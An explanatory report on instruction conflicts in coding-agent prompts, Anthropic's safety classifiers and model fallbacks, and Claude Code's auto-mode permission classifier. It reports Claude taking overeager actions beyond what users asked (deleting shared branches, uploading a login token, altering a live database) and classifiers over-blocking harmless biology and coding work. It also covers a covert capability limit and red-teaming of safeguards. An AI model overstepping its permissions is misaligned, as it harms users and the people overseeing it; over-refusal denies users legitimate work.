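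## Contradictory instructions in the system prompts of coding agents

Users noticed the malware reminder because work stopped. When two instructions contradict each other, a model usually follows one and keeps working, so users don't notice that it ignored the other. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for such contradictions in the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

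In February 2026, Claude Code's system prompt had 1,490 lines, covering security, writing style, more than 15 tools and the steps for common jobs. Codex's had 298 lines and Gemini CLI's had 245. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from modules when it starts, and Mason switched on every optional module, so many users would have received a shorter prompt.

### Comparing instructions in pairs

Mason systematically examined only Claude Code's prompt, first cutting it into 56 blocks and labeling each one by hand. The labels recorded whether a block required something, forbade it, gave advice or just supplied information, and which tools or subjects it covered. Mason then compared the blocks in pairs. If one block requires a tool and another forbids it, the two may contradict each other. Mason used further rules to look for repeated instructions, unclear priorities and instructions that rely on something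 another block takes away.

Running all five rules on every combination of blocks would have taken about 15,680 checks. Mason cut this to between 100 and 200, mainly by skipping combinations of blocks whose scopes didn't overlap, but this means a badly chosen label can hide a conflict.

The comparison produced 21 patterns. Four were direct contradictions, and 13 were rules that the prompt stated in two or three places. Of the other four, two involved unclear priorities and two involved hidden dependencies between blocks.

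The repeated rules did no obvious harm. For example, the prompt included the instruction for Claude to read a file before editing it in a general section and in the descriptions of the tools for editing and writing files. The three versions differed slightly in wording but agreed. However, a developer might someday change one and forget the others.

According to Mason, an ordinary program could find 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. This is encouraging because such a program could run every time a developer edits the prompt. But it would need information about what each block requires or forbids, which a person supplied in this case. Arbiter uses a language model for three of its five rules.

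### A task list that Claude must always and never use

All four direct contradictions involved TodoWrite, a tool Claude uses to keep a task list. The general instructions were to use it always and "VERY frequently", but the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) and opening a pull request (proposing changes to the other developers) were never to use it.

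A programmer might ask Claude to fix a login bug and commit the result. Claude puts both steps on its to-do list, fixes the bug and begins the commit. It can't then follow both of its instructions, because it is instructed to keep the list up to date in general but not to update it during a commit.

Most people would treat the commit rule as an exception to the general one, and Claude probably often did the same. In that case, the likely harm is a slightly outdated list. Mason rates these contradictions as critical based on the text alone, without running the agent to see which instruction it followed or whether users were worse off. Anthropic could also have easily fixed the problem by adding the exception to the general instruction.

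A more serious tension appeared in all three prompts, which told the agent to keep going until the task was finished but also to ask before acting when a task was ambiguous. It is not obvious which instruction takes priority. For example, an agent that finds a folder of old test data while tidying a project has to decide whether to delete it as part of the job or ask first.

### The plan-mode gap

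Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent works out what to do before changing the project. Plan mode restricts the tools that edit files. A separate general rule in the prompt prohibited Claude from using Bash, the command line, for file operations, in favor of the dedicated tools. That rule causes little trouble when the dedicated tools are available, but in plan mode they weren't, so Claude had no permitted way to write a file.

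This is usually what plan mode is for. But a user who is still planning might reasonably ask Claude to save its notes in the project, and the prompt had no instruction for that case. Claude could decline, or it could break one of the two rules and possibly make a change that plan mode should have prevented.

Of the 21 patterns, this was the only one Mason thought a simple program would miss. Both rules are prohibitions and they cover different tools, so they don't contradict each other. An agent can obey both by doing nothing. The problem appears only when someone picks a legitimate task and checks whether the rules leave any way to do it.

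Comparing rules in pairs can't reliably find cases where the rules together block a required task. If an agent has three tools that can write a file and three rules each forbid a different one, any two of the rules still leave a tool available, but all three together block the task. A developer could instead list what the agent must be able to do in each mode and confirm that the rules allow at least one way to do each task.

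### What ten language models noticed

Mason also gave each prompt to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. Mason showed each model the earlier models' notes and told it not to repeat them. The models graded their own observations from "curious" to "alarming".

| Agent | Lines in prompt | Models that read it | Observations | Graded "alarming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
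| Claude Code | 1,490 | 10 | 116 | 12 |
| Codex CLI | 298 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 3 | 21 | 2 |

Of the 152 observations, 41 received the lowest grade, so the total is not a count of faults. Some observations do describe real conflicts. Gemini's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, but it also limited output to fewer than three lines and prohibited routine narration of tool use. An agent that needs several tools for a task can hardly follow all three instructions.

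Mason also reports a conflict between two parts of Gemini CLI that seemed fine separately. One lets users save lasting preferences. The other summarizes a conversation when it gets too long for the model's context, using a fixed form that has no field for saved preferences. Mason concludes that the summary is bound to delete them. This would be true if the summary were the agent's only memory, as its instructions state. But Mason only read the text and did not test the program, which might reload the preferences from somewhere else.

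In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about the method. The original paper had said that the reading of each prompt continued until three models in a row voted against another pass. This was true only for Claude Code, and the other two readings stopped at the first such vote. The Claude Code reading would have stopped after eight models under the same rule, with 94 observations and without the last 22. Claude Code's high total therefore partly reflects a more thorough search.

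The original paper also relied on human review and agreement between models to guard against invented findings. But Mason kept no record of a human verdict on each observation, and the models could not confirm one another because they had been instructed not to repeat earlier findings. Mason now treats the idea that different models find different kinds of problem as a hypothesis, because a single model given the same instruction might also have moved on to new subjects.

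The 21 patterns are better supported, because a reader can look up the conflicting passages. But Mason alone drew the blocks, assigned the labels and decided what counted as a pattern, and nobody has independently repeated the exercise. Anthropic has also since changed the prompt, and by version 2.1.71, in early March, it had divided the prompt into sections and moved many tool descriptions elsewhere.

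### How much a contradiction changes behavior

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested some of the questions Mason left unanswered. The study used 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. A project file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, contained an instruction to begin every function Claude wrote or changed with a certain comment. In some sessions, a second file prohibited such comments inside functions.

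Claude added the comment required by the first rule to 63.7% of functions when nothing contradicted that rule and to 64.1% when a second file prohibited the comment, a negligible difference. Claude therefore broke the prohibition in about 64% of functions. A developer who had written only the second file would have seen its rule fail most of the time, with no error message to explain why.

The length of the project file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference either. The type of task mattered much more. Claude complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button but in only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, although McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

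McMillan added text around one rule and measured compliance with only that rule. Other researchers have increased the number of rules and scored all of them. In 2025, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Their paper, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, reports that the best model included 68% of the words when given all 500.

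That limit has since risen considerably. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some of the longer lists, apparently because combinations of ordinary words accidentally triggered a safety classifier, and Arize had to remove suspicious words before continuing.

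Many real instructions interfere with each other, though instructions to include particular words rarely do. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew instructions at random from a pool of 22 on format, length, wording and content. Models complied about 96% of the time when given one instruction. When given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

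In one example, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, and so could not obey four others, which asked for a heading, a short title, a separate summary line and all lowercase letters. The pool of 22 instructions contained 231 possible pairs, of which 15 were logically incompatible. A prompt with 20 instructions chosen at random from the pool had an 82% chance of including any given pair, so it typically contained about 12 incompatible pairs. No model could have scored 100%, and the scores make models look worse at following well-written prompts than they are. Still, Anand and Chattaraj found that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed more often than would be expected from the results for each instruction separately.

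Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, removed direct contradictions in advance and still found a decline. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, followed 88% of instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten. The researchers measured the tension in a set of k instructions with a conflict score:

c = (1/k) × the sum of cᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j,

where cᵢⱼ is the number of attempts in which the model failed to follow instructions i and j together. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

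The score rises steeply because each instruction has more others to conflict with, and the sum has k(k − 1) terms. Dividing the score by k − 1 gives the average number of failures per pair, which is 0.24 with two instructions and 0.23 with ten, so the pairs did not become harder to satisfy. The growing number of pairs also makes long prompts hard to review. Claude Code's 56 blocks form 1,540 pairs, and adding one block creates 56 more.

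Long lists of rules are also a problem for developers who need a model to follow every one. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay and counted the essays that broke none. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. No model exceeded 2% with 80. A small error rate for each rule is enough to produce most of this decline. If a model follows each rule 96.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all 40 rules in 24% of essays and all 80 in about 6%.

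Eighty checkable rules is a lot for one reply, but models have also struggled with far fewer. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model in that test fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

### Which instruction wins

OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user instructions, but publishing a ranking doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. The eight open models they tested followed each kind of instruction at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict.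 When the instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

Three of the models followed the system instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message. Testing each instruction alone would not have revealed this. The eight models are mostly small, and within one family the larger versions gave the system prompt more weight, so the lowest figures probably don't apply to leading products.

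*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that, on average, they followed the system prompt in 84.6% of its conflicts with the user. They complied least with rules about which tools they may call. Many of the user messages directly asked for something the system prompt prohibited, so the results may differ for accidental conflicts. Still, the finding is a good reason to enforce important tool restrictions in software as well as state them in the prompt.

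Telling a model which instructions take priority may not help much. *IHEval* (2025) added a paragraph telling models to put the system message first, then the user, then earlier conversation and tool results, but found no noticeable improvement in the models of that time.

Coding agents can receive conflicting instructions from system prompts, project files, user messages, tool descriptions and descriptions of reusable skills. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) compared the influence of these sources in a small experiment with nine older models and only four pairs of conflicting rules. The system prompt, project file and user message tied for the most influence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. Three of the nine models departed from this order.

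If this order of precedence holds more widely, it affects the rules that Claude Code's prompt stated several times. A developer who tightened the read-before-edit rule only in a tool's description might see little change, because the model would often follow the older version in the general section.

Huang and colleagues also ran a larger test of 12 models on realistic programming tasks. The models followed 72% to 86% of the rules, but every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, on rules that opposed its normal habits, as guardrails often do. The exact compliance rates are uncertain because a language model judged most of the results, and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time in a small comparison.

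### The limit on wordiness

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which includes a rare measurement of how one line in a system prompt affected a widely used product. One cause of a series of complaints about Claude Code was a short-lived instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task required more detail.

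The line reached the model the same way a safety rule would, and the same kind of review missed its side effects. Anthropic wrote it because the new Opus 4.7 was unusually wordy. The company also believed the extra words made the model better at hard problems, so a strict limit carried an obvious risk. Several weeks of internal tests found no decline.

The complaints had begun earlier, with two unrelated changes. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions idle for more than an hour. It fixed both by April 10. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the reports looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary complaints.

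Anthropic found the effect of the new line through ablation, removing lines from the prompt to learn what each contributed. It ran a broader set of tests than it had used before release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name the test or give a margin of error. Across many tests, one score may fall by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

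Anthropic doesn't identify the other prompt changes that contributed to the damage. A test of the line without them might have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and promised longer trials and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model that needs them. Under that rule, people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would not have received a limit designed for the behavior of Opus 4.7.

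Removing one line at a time works well for a harmful instruction that appears once, but it can mislead testers when a prompt repeats an instruction. If the instruction for Claude to read a file before editing it appears in three passages, deleting any one of them may change nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the rule is unnecessary. To learn what the rule does, the tester would have to delete all three together, which would first require a list of duplicates like the one Mason made.

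## Claude's safety classifiers and the switch to a weaker model

When a safety classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, a less capable Claude model often answers it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is a milder response than the refusal Claude Opus 4.7 gave when a classifier flagged Arize's word lists.

When a classifier flags a harmless request, switching to a weaker model does less damage than refusing, because the user still gets a reply. Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But a developer can also tolerate more mistakes when each one does less damage, and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag far more harmless requests than any earlier model's classifiers did.

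### Judging a reply together with the request

These classifiers descend from a system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). Anthropic wrote a set of plain-language rules, which it calls a constitution, about what Claude may help with. For example, the rules allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. Anthropic used the rules to generate training examples for two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies.

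Each classifier had only half of the context, just as the garden shop's output check received the insecticide reply without the question about wasps. A harmful exchange can pass both classifiers if neither half looks harmful alone, and a harmless exchange can trigger either one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes, each time together with the conversation so far. One flag stops the rest of the reply.

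The researchers had red-teamers try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons, and counted every method that worked on most of the questions as a serious weakness. The red-teamers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The share of ordinary queries refused also fell by about half. A change in strictness alone would not usually lower both rates. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies, which may account for some of the improvement.

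The larger model made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost in two steps.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
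| Internal probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third system, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. Because it processed everything, the small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's computing. For the final version, the researchers replaced it with a probe, which takes the numbers Claude already computes as it writes and applies the same kind of formula that Zheng and colleagues used to describe refusals. The probe needs almost no extra computing, so only the exchanges that reach the larger classifier add much. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 system added 23.7%.

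A probe that scores every word could stop a reply because of one odd word, so the researchers trained it on averages over 16 tokens. When they tested the probe by itself, it still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second check is therefore especially useful to scientists.

The lowest weakness rate in the table comes from a single finding in 198,000 attempts, so luck could explain much of its lead over the two systems above it. The evidence for the reduction in cost is much stronger.

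### What the 0.05% figure covers

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the classifiers checked real requests without affecting the replies. They screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figure therefore doesn't apply to Fable 5, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, whose classifiers also cover cybersecurity and, in two of the three, much more of biology.

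The 0.05% includes every query the system would have refused, harmful or not, so the true rate of wrong blocks may be lower. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals. But that older figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

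### Which model takes over

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building the most advanced language models, and distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

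Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came later and have different rules. Anthropic gives the current rules in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Model that receives the request | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building advanced language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 9 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Hidden limits, no switch |
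| Fable 5 and 5.1 later in 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Flagged cybersecurity requests are not switched to Opus 5, even when they come from Opus 5.5, presumably because Opus 5 would flag many of them too. Requests can also be blocked without a switch to another model. Opus 5 keeps biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, and these can still block a request. Both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also block suspected distillation outright.

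Claude's own apps switch models automatically, but developers who call the models from their own software have to set up switching themselves. If they don't, a flagged request returns a refusal with a stated category, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The refusal has status code 200, which normally indicates success, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake it for a finished answer.

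### After the switch

Anthropic's classifiers check everything Opus 5.5 reads, including files, web search results, saved memories and material from connected services. If a teacher planning science lessons uploads a textbook chapter on poisons, the chapter could trigger a switch to Opus 5 even if the teacher only typed "write a quiz".

Opus 5 writes the quiz, and the teacher gets a notice about the switch. The app then stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation. If the teacher next asks for help scheduling a museum trip, Opus 5 will handle that too, even though that request would not trigger any classifier on its own.

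Because the weaker model stays selected, a small error rate can affect many replies. If a classifier flags each message with probability p and the user never switches back, the weaker model writes, on average, this share of the replies in a conversation of n messages:

1 − (1/n) × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ].

In a hypothetical example where each conversation has 40 messages and each message has a 1% chance of being flagged, a third of conversations switch at some point, and the weaker model writes 18% of all replies. The share of flagged requests can therefore greatly understate how often users get the weaker model.

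The teacher can switch back to Opus 5.5, but the classifier may flag the chapter again because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. That advice is less useful when the trigger was in a file or a saved memory rather than the user's own wording, because the user may not know what to remove.

The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request, so the user has to edit the message and try again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation while they decide whether to rewrite the request or send it to the weaker model. This avoids an unwanted switch but also stops long, unattended tasks.

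A wrong block can also cost money. If a request is blocked before the model writes anything, Anthropic doesn't charge for it when it concerns cybersecurity, but does when it concerns biology, distillation or building advanced language models. Anthropic says that charging discourages coordinated attacks, and that wrong blocks were rarest in these three categories as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless question triggers a switch therefore pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer, minus a credit for text the second model has to reprocess.

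Organizations that do legitimate security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser restrictions. The program gives some of them freer access to Opus 5 but doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. A verified security tester therefore has to choose between the exemption and the newer model, and may run into more blocks after switching to Opus 5.5.

### Fable 5's launch and the biologists

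Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. By comparison, if each query had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, as in the Sonnet 4.5 test, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag. The rate also differed greatly between users, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries.

The day after the launch, the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the next day, the question no longer caused a switch. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) described a similar problem for Mike Famulare, a researcher who models the spread of disease. Nearly every session he started in Claude Code switched models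 on the first turn, even when his message was "hello".

The material around the greeting is more likely to have triggered the classifiers than the greeting itself, which can't plausibly have looked dangerous. Claude Code can load a project's instructions at the start of a session, and the classifiers check those instructions too. A disease researcher's instructions would naturally mention disease.

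*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends Anthropic's decision to start with a broad classifier. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that harmful and beneficial research are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the disease organism, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The broad one let people in other fields use Fable 5 right away.

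This is a strong argument if delay was the only alternative. Biologists would have had to use Opus 4.8 in either case, and everyone else gained. But the argument doesn't cover users like Famulare, for whom the safeguard interfered with whole sessions, including work unrelated to biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

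Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in early August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On August 7 it announced that, in its tests, the retrained classifier triggered about 85% fewer switches. Users could expect far fewer switches when they asked about lab results, symptoms or ordinary coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch, by then to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

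The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones. Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research but published no miss rate, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient boundary. The change also reached Anthropic's own apps and platform before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so for a time the same question could go to a different model depending on where the customer had bought access.

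### More blocks on ordinary code

Meanwhile, wrong blocks had become more common for programmers. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

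In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, so it is unclear how much protection the extra blocks provided. One of those models was Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests. A programmer whose debugging request triggers a switch therefore gets a weaker assistant, even though that assistant could already do the work that prompted the new classifier.

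Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks some requests it expects to be harmless, as a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches these requests before anything dangerous. On this view, the Amazon researchers had entered the margin but had not obtained the abilities that Anthropic most wanted to protect. Because the margin is deliberate, it is hard to call the blocking of a harmless request simply an error. In a later account of its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the most harmless uses and says the classifiers aren't meant to block them, but that the margin will still cause some blocks.

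Anthropic loosened the restrictions somewhat with Fable 5.1. According to its system card, the model's safeguards wrongly block less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic worried that other companies would use Fable 5 to speed up work on powerful AI without adequate safety measures. When a classifier detected such work, one of the original safeguards made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, rather than switching to a weaker model. The possible methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal state. Anthropic has since removed the original description of this safeguard from its system card, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves it.

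Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so the effect on those organizations could have been large. If they produced 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. The percentage would be lower if they used Claude more than average.

Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was limiting other people's research while continuing to use the model for its own.

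Secrecy also makes mistaken blocks harder to correct. After a visible switch, a user can complain, rephrase the request or try another product. A user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame their own code or conclude that the idea doesn't work. Anthropic then misses complaints that would help it find its mistakes.

On June 10, Anthropic apologized and announced that these requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower and so make fewer wrong blocks. This reasoning suggests that a visible safeguard could make more wrong blocks, and Anthropic did warn that they might increase while it refined the classifiers. Willison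 welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of restriction entirely.

### Testing a model that may hand over its work

Critics of the hidden limits had also worried that the limits would prevent researchers from testing the model properly. The visible switches caused trouble for testers too, because some had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count toward Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, compared their choices.

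Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One set included Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked 2nd by the first method, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th by the second. If nothing else differed between the two scores, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, which is about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

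Vals AI's overall index was 75.14% with the substitute answers and 74.92% without them, so someone who looked only at that index would have missed the problem with science questions.

Both GPQA scores are useful, but for different customers. The higher score approximates what a user of Claude's app would get, while the lower is closer to what a developer who hasn't set up a fallback would get. Neither measures the scientific ability of the underlying model, which is available without the biology safeguards only through restricted access.

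Artificial Analysis, another testing company, reported a single score that combined both models' results. About 8% of the tasks in its main index had switched to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions, and Fable 5 still came first. Switches were harder to track in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, because some happened in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded these in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted. Some of that gap may reflect differences in task difficulty, since the classifiers didn't divert tasks at random.

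All these scores date from the first version of the classifiers. After the August rewrite, Fable 5 would probably answer more of the biology questions itself, but someone would have to rerun the tests to confirm this.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, published no verified score for Fable 5 because of a different safeguard, Anthropic's policy of keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Anthropic does this partly to detect misuse spread over many requests and partly to find requests blocked by mistake. The foundation keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it declined to submit them because Anthropic would store them.

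## Permission rules and two-stage checking in Claude Code's auto mode

A classifier that wrongly blocks a question may leave the user with a weaker answer, but a check that wrongly blocks an agent's action can interrupt hours of work. If the check misses a harmful action, the agent may delete something that nobody can restore. Claude Code originally handled these risks by asking users to approve most commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

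Before auto mode, programmers could avoid permission prompts only by either running Claude in a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs new settings for each new capability, or turning the prompts off and accepting the risk. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier reviews the riskier actions in the programmer's place. Anthropic released it as a research preview on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened it to all users in July.

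The classifier is mainly meant to catch accidents. Anthropic has internally logged cases where Claude deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agent is pursuing the user's goal but goes further than the user would want.

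### The order of the checks

If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a shop's checkout page, run the tests and clean up old branches, each action goes through up to three checks.

The programmer's own permission rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. If a rule allows the project's test command, the tests run immediately.

If no rule applies, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without further review. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits through version control, which records changes to the code. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this exemption does not cover some sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings.

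Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to the classifier. Its first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-token answer, block or allow. If the answer is allow, the action runs. If it is block, a second stage receives the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic says the classifier would block the deletion of branches on a shared server in a case like this one, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

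In the March design, both stages received the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because a persuasive but mistaken one could sway the classifier, and the tool output because it might contain hostile instructions. But without this information, if Claude cancels a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

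Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at recognizing overeager actions. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses but also made it block things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added some context, such as the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, a report on whether there are any.

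### What the second stage prevents and lets through

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would wrongly flag 850, and the second would still block 40 of those, or about 5%. Of 100 overeager actions, the first stage would flag about 93, and the second would still block 83. The second stage would therefore release about 11% of the actions the first had correctly flagged.

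Having a second layer confirm blocks reduced wrong blocks but increased misses, as it usually does. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers avoided the increase in misses partly because they had better information than their predecessors. In auto mode, the second stage has no more information than the first, but it has more opportunity to reason about it.

The trade-off still looks worthwhile for ordinary programming. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, for every 10,000 harmless actions the second stage would prevent 810 wrong blocks and let through one more dangerous action. The calculation would be different for someone working on a hospital's live database.

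In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. The first stage gives no reasons, so these mistakes presumably came from the second. Reasoning lets the second stage correct most false alarms, but it can also lead that stage to infer permission the user never gave. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

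A third test supports this explanation. It used 1,000 machine-written attempts to send private data outside the company. A user's consent is less likely to be in doubt in such cases, and the second stage overturned only about 4% of the first stage's correct flags.

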